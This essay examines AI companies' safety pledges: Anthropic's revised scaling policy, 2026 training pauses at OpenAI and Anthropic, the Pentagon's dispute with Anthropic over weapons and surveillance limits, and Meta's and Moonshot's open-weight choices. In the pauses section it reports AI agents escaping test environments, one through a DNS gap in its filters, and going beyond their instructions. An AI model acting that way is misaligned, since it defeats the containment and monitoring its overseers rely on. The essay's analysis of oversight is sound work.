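Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had changed more than a method. He said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, an image Karnofsky also used in defending version 3.0. When Habryka asked whether Anthropic had broken an earlier understanding that it wouldn't push AI capabilities forward, he recalled, staff answered that any such understanding was vague, whereas the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold them to.

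Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have got this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he was surprised by how few specific examples anyone gave of who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it. He also said he had always expected large changes, since new projects often end up looking nothing like the original plan.

The 2023 text partly supports both of them. Anthropic warned that the policy would change, but it also said it expected "most updates to this process to be incremental", and its examples were adding a level or adjusting the tests. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the details would change but the pledge would stay. Anthropic's statement to the British government is a fairly specific example of the company using the pledge to persuade someone.

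Habryka also argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. In his view, no one could ever tell from the policy when Anthropic would actually pause, because that depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. If they didn't, they would rewrite the policy. He would have objected less if Anthropic had presented the RSP as an internal document published for transparency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made similar objections. Another critic pointed to financial interests, noting that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that the company was heading for a stock market listing.

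Habryka is right about the pause but goes too far if he means that the policy committed Anthropic to nothing. Anthropic could change the policy only in public and with its board's approval, and until it did, employees could insist that the company follow it. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests and answers, because it needed them to meet the ASL-3 standard. A promise that its maker can revise can still lead to useful work while keeping it is not too burdensome. It is much less likely to stop a company from doing something it badly wants to do. Anthropic's log of updates records no pause under the pledge, and the company withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become very burdensome.

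The text of version 3.0 gives grounds for GovAI's mixed verdict. Anthropic now has to publish much more about the dangers of its models, including when it thinks they pose a serious risk. Some of its reasoning will also go to outside reviewers, but it has no general duty to act on what they find.

### The pauses of 2026

Within six months, OpenAI tested the idea that a company wouldn't or shouldn't pause alone, announcing on August 18 that it had paused some of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and that OpenAI moved resources into safety. The pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. It lasted two weeks for OpenAI's newest models, but the company kept its largest planned run on hold, according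 to the Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behavior. The system continually used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

The next escape came on September 20, when an AI agent that OpenAI had given a search task found a gap in the filters on its training environment and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) explained that the gap was in the handling of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in soon afterward. On September 25 the company said it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any other use of them that involved tools. It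 said it would not restart the run that led to the escape and warned that there might be more pauses, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at its tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the danger of unauthorized behavior.

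On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models, and had therefore postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by then.

| Announced | Company | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
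|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models, for two weeks; the largest run for longer | More evidence that its safeguards worked |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its latest models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety |

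Amodei also announced a standing rule. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The rule is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with less and less human involvement. Amodei called the rule experimental and a small first step toward a speed limit.

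The pledge probably won't slow Anthropic down much. If the company produced such a model every three months, 14 days would be about 15% of the time between models, and its researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The rule might be more useful for testing, since it gives staff two weeks to find out whether a model is trustworthy before it helps build its successor. It is also the kind of fixed means that Anthropic had been removing from its policy, and anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it was followed. Its effect depends heavily on who decides whether a model "advances the frontier".

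Outsiders had trouble telling whether the pauses were genuine. After OpenAI's August announcement, skeptics quoted by 刘 wondered whether "paused for safety" might become an excuse for training runs that were going badly. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Anthropic's announcement for discussion in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic may soon have a better answer, because in September Amodei (2026) committed the company, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He called this the key to verifying any promise about pace. By November the evaluators had started work.

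Mowshowitz objected to the strategy behind the delay. Amodei argues that by staying near the front and behaving responsibly, Anthropic leads others to copy its precautions, which he calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the company is also encouraging others to race toward superintelligence, and that its idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate". He accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but said that at other times it doesn't.

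### Pausing without a pledge

No rule required Anthropic's delay. The company used the freedom it had spelled out in version 3.1, and the conditions in its appendix on competitors didn't obviously apply. So a company can pause without a standing pledge, and critics who expected it never would were too pessimistic.

OpenAI's case is less clear because it had a relevant policy. Before the August pause, OpenAI found that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and this finding triggered stricter internal requirements. An if-then commitment therefore seems to have contributed to the pause, along with the attack on Hugging Face.

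Neither company fell behind because it paused, at least in the short run. Instead of speeding up after OpenAI's first pause, Amodei called a few weeks later for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman supported him. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed an open letter on pacing AI development, which both companies endorsed. This is some evidence against the fear that a company that stops alone just gives the lead to someone worse. But the pauses lasted weeks, and Anthropic's argument in February was about stopping until it had built safeguards that might be impossible.

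For the same reason, the pauses are weak evidence of what a company would do if stopping were very expensive. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, less than two weeks after a listing that raised $81 billion. Whatever caused the rise, investors evidently weren't alarmed by losing six weeks. A pledge would be most useful when investors were alarmed and the company's leaders were tempted to continue.

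A pledge can also make a company stop earlier. OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had escaped, and in July it had resumed its cybersecurity tests three days after agents crashed one of its servers. Anthropic's 2023 policy was meant to stop training before anything went wrong, but its specific triggers might have missed these cases. The policy was mostly about what people might do with a model, and Anthropic had assumed that an ASL-3 model would be "unlikely to overcome even simple security measures" that kept it from stealing its own weights. The trouble in 2026 came from agents that went beyond their instructions during a company's own training and tests. The detailed tests and lists of 2023 would have needed rewriting, but the general rule of stopping training when safeguards fall behind suited the new danger well.

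Amodei's November decision follows that rule closely. Anthropic waited because its safeguards weren't good enough for the next model. But the company chose the standard at the time, hasn't written it into its policy, and will decide for itself in January whether it has met it. Amodei also wrote that if he and his colleagues ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". In 2023 Anthropic had tied stopping to test results, but stopping now depends on what its leaders believe.

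In November he proposed several laws, including one "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. This is essentially the 2023 pledge applied to every company, and it is consistent with Anthropic's argument that no developer should have to stop alone. It fits less well with the company's complaint that thresholds are too ambiguous to act on. If Anthropic's own staff couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, a regulator would have the same difficulty and would also face a company's lawyers arguing that it hadn't.

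## Pledges against particular uses: Google and Anthropic on weapons and surveillance

A prohibition is the most specific kind of commitment an AI organization can make, because it names something the organization will never do. To follow its pledge to pause training, Anthropic had to judge how dangerous a model was and whether its safeguards were good enough, but a company that has promised not to build weapons mostly needs to know what it is building and for whom. Google made that promise in 2018 and withdrew it in 2025. In February 2026, two days after weakening its pause pledge, Anthropic refused to give up two limits on military use of its model Claude, and the US government tried to cut it off from federal business.

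### Google's list of 2018

Google's prohibition came out of a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon program for which the company had developed AI to analyze drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the program in April 2018 and dozens resigned in May. Google decided not to renew the contract. On June 7, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles for AI and a list of applications Google would not pursue.

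The list, which Google's *AI Principles* later reproduced, ruled out four things: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*.

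These entries were less absolute than they looked. Under the first, Google could still pursue a risky technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons entry, as quoted in City AM's *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles*, depended on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation". That test works for a missile guidance system but much less well for a general-purpose model, which an army can use both to write memos and to choose targets.

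The list may not have barred Project Maven. Software that picks out vehicles and people in drone footage may help someone decide whom to strike, but Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was analysis. After protesters got rid of the contract, Google adopted a rule that might have allowed it to sign a similar one.

### The revision of February 2025

Google removed the list in February 2025 and announced the change in *Responsible AI*, a post by Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior executive. Its new principles commit it to pursuing AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and in line with international law and human rights. Google had applied nearly the same balancing test to the first entry on the old list, and it now applied the test to all uses, including weapons.

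The two executives argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. They also noted that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published with the revision, described the company's approach as having "evolved over the years".

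The argument about democracies is a reasonable case for more military work, and perhaps for deleting the entry on weapons. But it does little to explain why Google also deleted the entry on surveillance, since a company that wants democracies to prevail has no obvious need to reserve the right to help with surveillance that violates international norms. The new principles still mention human rights, but as a factor for Google to consider when it evaluates a project, whereas the old list prohibited projects that violated them.

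Human Rights Watch responded that the change showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for law. Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained that Google had dropped the commitment without consulting its employees or the public. In 2018, employees were fighting a particular contract and could threaten to leave while Google was still deciding. The 2025 change involved no particular contract, and Google announced it only after making it, so the objections came too late to affect it.

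Five months later, in July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork on these deals through a lawsuit and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). PC Gamer reported that Google still calls its AI Principles its "north star standards".

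### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a usage policy that Anthropic wrote for them. The policy was already looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The most detailed account of the dispute over these limits is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

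In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. For three months Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" language go into every contract for AI services.

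Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

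Amodei refused publicly on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he gave different reasons for the two limits. Mass domestic surveillance, he wrote, is "incompatible with democratic values". The law doesn't prevent it, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, because he considered today's AI "simply not reliable enough". He conceded that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and said he had offered to help the Department make them more reliable.

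Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he meant this, the two sides disagreed little about the uses themselves, and the dispute was over who gets to decide.

The Pentagon had a serious argument on that point. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's unelected executives, and a commander needs to know that a tool will be available in an emergency. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued for the conservative America First Policy Institute that a vendor which "reserves control over lawful military uses" creates operational uncertainty. But the Pentagon could have avoided that uncertainty by buying from another vendor, and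 Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### What the refusal cost

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. He made the formal designation on March 3.

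More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if the measures remained in place, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. These estimates come from the plaintiff, though Lin noted that the government had not rebutted them.

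The government's conduct suggests that it wasn't very afraid of Claude. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding security flaws.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes with separate routes of appeal.

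| 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Suspended the measures while the case continued |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the second statute |
| August 27 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Ruled the measures before it unlawful |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the second statute, 2–1 |

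Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret security clearance. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Lin also held that the company didn't meet the legal definition of such a risk. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

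The majority in Washington gave much more weight to the Department's judgment. It found "ample support" for concluding that continuing to build Claude into military systems posed a risk under the second statute, a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

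The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely, because the same court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has defeated the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems.

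### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. Altman said the Pentagon had accepted two of OpenAI's principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These principles sound almost identical to the limits Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's business for defending.

The difference was in the wording. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, and its limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law or the Department's own policy requires human control. That policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. On surveillance, OpenAI first pointed to existing law, the weakness Amodei had complained about. After criticism, it said in early March that it had added language against deliberately monitoring Americans, including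 with data the government buys. So OpenAI may have ended up close to Anthropic's position on surveillance but further from it on weapons.

OpenAI said it would rely on its own safety software as well as the contract. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and his own company's protection was no stronger in this respect. Lin described Anthropic's restrictions as "a purely contractual limit". The company can't shut a model down once the military has it. It also can't see what the military asks Claude to do, so if the Pentagon had broken the agreement, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from the press.

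### Why Google gave way and Anthropic didn't

Google wrote its prohibition on a principles page, which it could change whenever it chose, without anyone else's consent. Anthropic's limits were in terms the Pentagon had accepted as a customer, so the Pentagon couldn't remove them unless Anthropic agreed. This protected the limits from being weakened gradually, because someone at Anthropic had to approve or refuse the change on a particular day.

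But the contract's restrictions bound the customer and didn't oblige Anthropic to keep insisting on them, so they don't explain why it said no. If Amodei had signed the new terms on February 27, no member of the public could have sued him. Anthropic had already waived most of its other restrictions for the military. It kept these two because its leaders cared about them more than they cared about the business.

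Publicity made it harder for Anthropic to retreat. Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a January essay, and repeated his views to the New York Times in February. By the time Hegseth set his deadline, giving in would have embarrassed Anthropic in front of its staff and customers. The publicity also seems to have made the punishment worse. Lin thought the government might have quietly reached a deal with Anthropic after making an example of it.

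Outsiders also rallied to Anthropic in a way they hadn't been able to for Google's list. Employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting the company, as did retired military officers and 149 former judges. Google's critics in 2025 had only an edited web page to argue about, while Anthropic's supporters had a deadline, a named official and a threatened company.

The two companies also disagreed about how the danger had changed. Google's executives put more weight on the risk that democracies would fall behind in AI, which gave them a reason to drop the company's prohibition. Amodei shares that worry, and his statement opens with the need to defeat "autocratic adversaries". But he thought AI had also made a democratic government's abuse of surveillance more dangerous, because combing through millions of people's records no longer takes a large staff of clerks. That gave Anthropic a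 reason to keep its own prohibition.

Money probably explains less than it seems to. Google had military contracts to gain, but Anthropic had more to lose relative to its size. Anthropic could also have reused the argument it had just made about pausing, that a careful company that stops alone leaves the field to careless ones. Hegseth came close to making the same argument when he mentioned his other vendors. He was partly right, since the Pentagon began testing replacements within months. One company's prohibition keeps its own product out of a use, but doesn't prevent that use unless the product is much better than the alternatives or other companies adopt the same prohibition.

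### Whether prohibitions last longer than methods

Prohibitions arguably go out of date more slowly than promises to use a particular method. Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety buffer, for example, because the buffer relied on measurements nobody could make. A ban on mass surveillance doesn't depend on any technique working. It prohibits something close to the harm itself and leaves the company free to choose how it does everything else. As Amodei argued, better technology can even strengthen the case for such a ban.

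A pledge against a particular use works best when the objection is to the act itself. Amodei's reason for refusing to help with mass surveillance would apply even to a flawless model, but his reason for refusing autonomous weapons applies only while models are unreliable. If models improve enough, the weapons limit will become an outdated means. He did not say how reliable a model would have to be or who would judge. Anthropic blurred the distinction in its dealings with the Pentagon. In January Amodei wrote that the limits arose from how "these particular models behave", but the company also said that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Better engineering could remove the objection under the first explanation, but under the second the limits are part of the end the company was founded to serve.

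A broad ban can also block uses that almost everyone would want. Suppose a hundred missiles are approaching a city and a person can't approve each interception in time. A system that picks its own targets and fires would count as fully autonomous under the definition in Amodei's statement, even if it only targets missiles. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades. Google's 2018 wording works better here, because shooting down a missile doesn't injure anyone, or at least isn't meant to. But that wording would not have restricted surveillance software or a targeting system that leaves the last decision to a soldier.

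One answer is to allow exceptions. Michael told the court that in a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to cross one of its lines. If his account is right, that was a poor solution for missile defense, which is automated because there isn't time for a phone call. It also gave the Pentagon its best evidence that Anthropic wanted "an approval role" in military operations. An exemption for defense against missiles and drones, written into the contract beforehand, would have required Anthropic to give up very little, and the military wouldn't have needed to call.

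## Open model weights: Meta's retreat and Moonshot's filtering

Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's terms because the Pentagon needed its agreement to use the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model without asking, and the developer has no way to recall or alter the downloaded copies if it later changes its mind. For several years, Meta was the best-known large company to release its main models this way. It released its new flagship closed in April 2026, then partly returned to open weights in August. The Chinese company Moonshot AI kept publishing its weights but tried to make the model less dangerous.

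### Zuckerberg's case in 2024

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave his reasons in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with the Llama 3.1 model in July 2024. By "open source" he meant that anyone could download the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of the term, had already objected that Llama 2 didn't qualify because Meta restricted its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*.

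He made a different safety argument for each source of harm. For accidents, he argued that open models are safer because many outsiders can inspect them. For deliberate misuse by individuals and small groups, he relied on a balance of power in which everyone has similar models, but governments and large institutions can stop criminals by running theirs on far more computers. He thought secrecy would do little against a state such as China, since its spies could probably steal the weights anyway. If these arguments are sound, they apply to any developer.

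The commercial claims were about Meta in particular. Zuckerberg complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. Meta didn't sell access to its models, so it lost no revenue by giving them away, whereas OpenAI would have. He also expected competition to be so close that giving away any one model wouldn't lose Meta much of a lead. Time observed that openness had also put Meta's rivals under financial pressure.

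Zuckerberg attached few conditions in the letter. He said Meta would test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and he thought their risks should be compared with the harm someone could already do using a search engine. He didn't say what test result would make Meta keep a model closed. He wrote that Llama would become the industry standard by staying competitive, efficient and open "generation after generation". This was a prediction about how to win a market, but a developer choosing a model to build on could easily have taken it as a promise.

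Zuckerberg was more guarded on a podcast in 2024, where he acknowledged that a significant change in what models could do might make it irresponsible to release them openly, as Nolan (2025) recalled in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. Meta had therefore reserved the right to stop releasing models openly, but not in the text developers were most likely to read.

### From Llama to Muse

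Meta made the exception part of its official position a year later. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement dated July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", which he didn't name, and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

By then Meta had formed a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without its weights. Outside developers could use it only through a private preview for selected partners, which Fortune (2026) noted was more restrictive than the paid services of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Its releases since then have been mixed.

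| 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer, small enough for a personal computer | Open |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision on opening them |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest | Closed |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open, a version of 1.2 | Open |

In the same month as the first Muse Spark, Meta issued the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is its policy on catastrophic risk. The framework lists an "open release" as one of several ways to deploy a model, alongside internal use and a closed release. Meta based its danger thresholds on outcomes, such as a cyberattack with large-scale casualties, because these are "more stable and enduring" than the abilities of any particular model. This is the argument for fixing ends and leaving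 means open, and Meta applied it to openness too. Its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk would decide whether a model was safe to deploy.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject on August 10 in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He repeated the balance-of-power argument with an example: one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, defenders would use theirs to repair every system. He wrote that Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon", and the word "some" is a large change from 2024.

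He also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. This procedural commitment is sensible for a company whose founder controls it, but its force depends on how willing the directors are to overrule him.

As of mid-October, Meta was releasing the weights of good models, but not its best ones. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranked Muse Wonder with the leading models from OpenAI and Google, and put Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open models that had been out for about two months or more. The licence is also restrictive, since a business with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta, and users must accept Meta's rules for using the model.

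### Why Meta changed course

Meta cited safety as its reason for caution in 2025, but the timing of its policy changes fits that reason badly. It became cautious while the concerns were still too vague to name. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reported that Meta went back to open weights in August 2026, after AI models, including one of its own, had broken into other companies' systems. The danger is certainly more concrete now than when Zuckerberg wrote his first letter, so if new evidence of danger had been driving the policy, the opposite order would have made more sense.

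The safety explanation is more plausible if Meta decided to withhold only models that would give attackers something they couldn't already download. Muse Spark Open easily passes that test because stronger Chinese models were already available, but Muse Wonder might not. Meta also gave the open version extra safety training, which may be why it came out ten weeks after the closed one. But a company protecting its most valuable product would make the same choices.

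Competition explains more, and the best evidence is that Zuckerberg contradicted himself. In 2024 he thought opening a model gave away little because rivals were so close behind. In his 2026 essay he described the same close race but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was writing about America's lead over other countries, but a company that believes this about countries is unlikely to give its best model to its own rivals.

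Meta's commercial position had changed as well. The Llama models had received a "middling reaction", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), so openness had not made Llama the standard Zuckerberg wanted. When Zuckerberg first signaled the change, Bellan (2025) noted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* that closed models are easier to make money from. A report carried by Jewish World Review likewise described Meta's new models as ones it could keep proprietary and charge for. Meta now sells access through an API, and Zuckerberg plans to auction extra computing power to users. One premise of the 2024 letter, that Meta had no such revenue to lose, is no longer true.

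Publishing the weights of a finished model costs little compared with training it, so the main financial consideration is probably revenue. Meta hasn't cited cost as a reason for closing its models. The revenue limit in the new licence suggests that Meta wants a share of what other large companies earn from its open models.

The partial return also has commercial advantages. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open models that would have outranked the best Western one if Meta and the American company Reflection had not released theirs. He also found that developers adopt Western open models much more readily than Chinese ones of similar quality. Meta was struggling to lead among closed models but could lead among American open ones. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated the August announcements as one more attempt to fix a struggling strategy.

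The argument about power may still be sincere. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open models, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's. But the argument no longer requires openness as it did in 2024. If the end is to put AI in everybody's hands, free use of a closed model through WhatsApp also serves it. Meta would then keep the power to change or withdraw the model, and Zuckerberg's essay is largely about the danger of a few companies having that power.

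Platformer's more basic objection was that the essay recasts AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the urgent problem is whether anyone can control these systems. Zuckerberg does address control, but his answer is again to have many competing AI agents check one another, and adding agents doesn't help if most of them share the same flaw.

### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot had more reason than most open developers to worry about hacking. Its previous model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. The weights followed "as promised" under a restrictive licence, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Government testers had tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to stealing data. TechInformed reported that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the strongest open model of June and 28.5 for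 the leading American models. According to Forkast, K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%. Moonshot released the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November.

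Filtering has an advantage over the extra safety training that Meta used. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse requests it could fulfill, and someone who has the weights can train the refusals away, often quickly. If the model never learned a technique, an attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

The scores suggest that Moonshot's filter provided only a little of this protection. The new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points on its predecessor without the filter and gained 48 with it, so the filter prevented about a sixth of the increase. The filter looks more effective when measured by the failure rate, which it doubled from 9.5% to 19%. That would matter to an attacker who gets one chance, but a person running the model at home can try as often as the hardware allows, with no company watching. If failures were random, at least one of two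 attempts at a task would succeed about 96% of the time. If the model fails at the same hard tasks every time, repetition won't help, and the filter gives more protection. The overall score doesn't show which is the case.

The filtering had only a small effect, probably because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program, notice a mistake and write code to test it has most of what it needs to exploit the mistake, and Moonshot couldn't remove those skills without ruining the product. Gaps in training data may still matter, though. The Decoder suggested that K3 was weaker at hacking than expected for its general ability because, as a US official alleged, Moonshot had trained it on the answers of Anthropic's models, which block advanced requests about attacks. If so, those accidental gaps limited K3's hacking much more than deliberate filtering limited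 its successor's.

Filtering is a reasonable precaution for companies that want to keep publishing weights, but it is a poor substitute for deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish. Moonshot kept its method of releasing open weights and made a modest change to the product. If an 81% score is already unacceptable, that change wasn't enough.

### What a company cannot take back

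A change of policy on open weights affects only models that the developer hasn't released yet, whereas Anthropic's revised pause pledge governed everything the company did from that day on. If Moonshot announced tomorrow that publishing K3 was a mistake, the 1.4 terabytes of weights would still be on other people's machines. The Decoder quotes a warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

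This undermines a common way of handling uncertainty, going ahead and correcting course if something goes wrong. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg takes this approach to biological weapons, writing that if harmful examples appear, "we should adjust our strategy". If the model ran on Meta's own computers, Meta could block a type of request the same afternoon. If the weights were published, whoever produced the harmful examples would still have the model. Meta's framework has a similar weakness. It requires Meta to update its risk report when circumstances change, such as after a major incident, but updating the report doesn't affect the copies people already have.

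A released model can also become more dangerous over time, because other people will build better tools around it and train it further. Testers therefore have to estimate what it will be able to do in a few years. Meta tries to assess how users might enhance a model's abilities, but it can't test tools that nobody has invented. Licences don't solve the problem, since an acceptable-use policy won't deter someone planning a crime.

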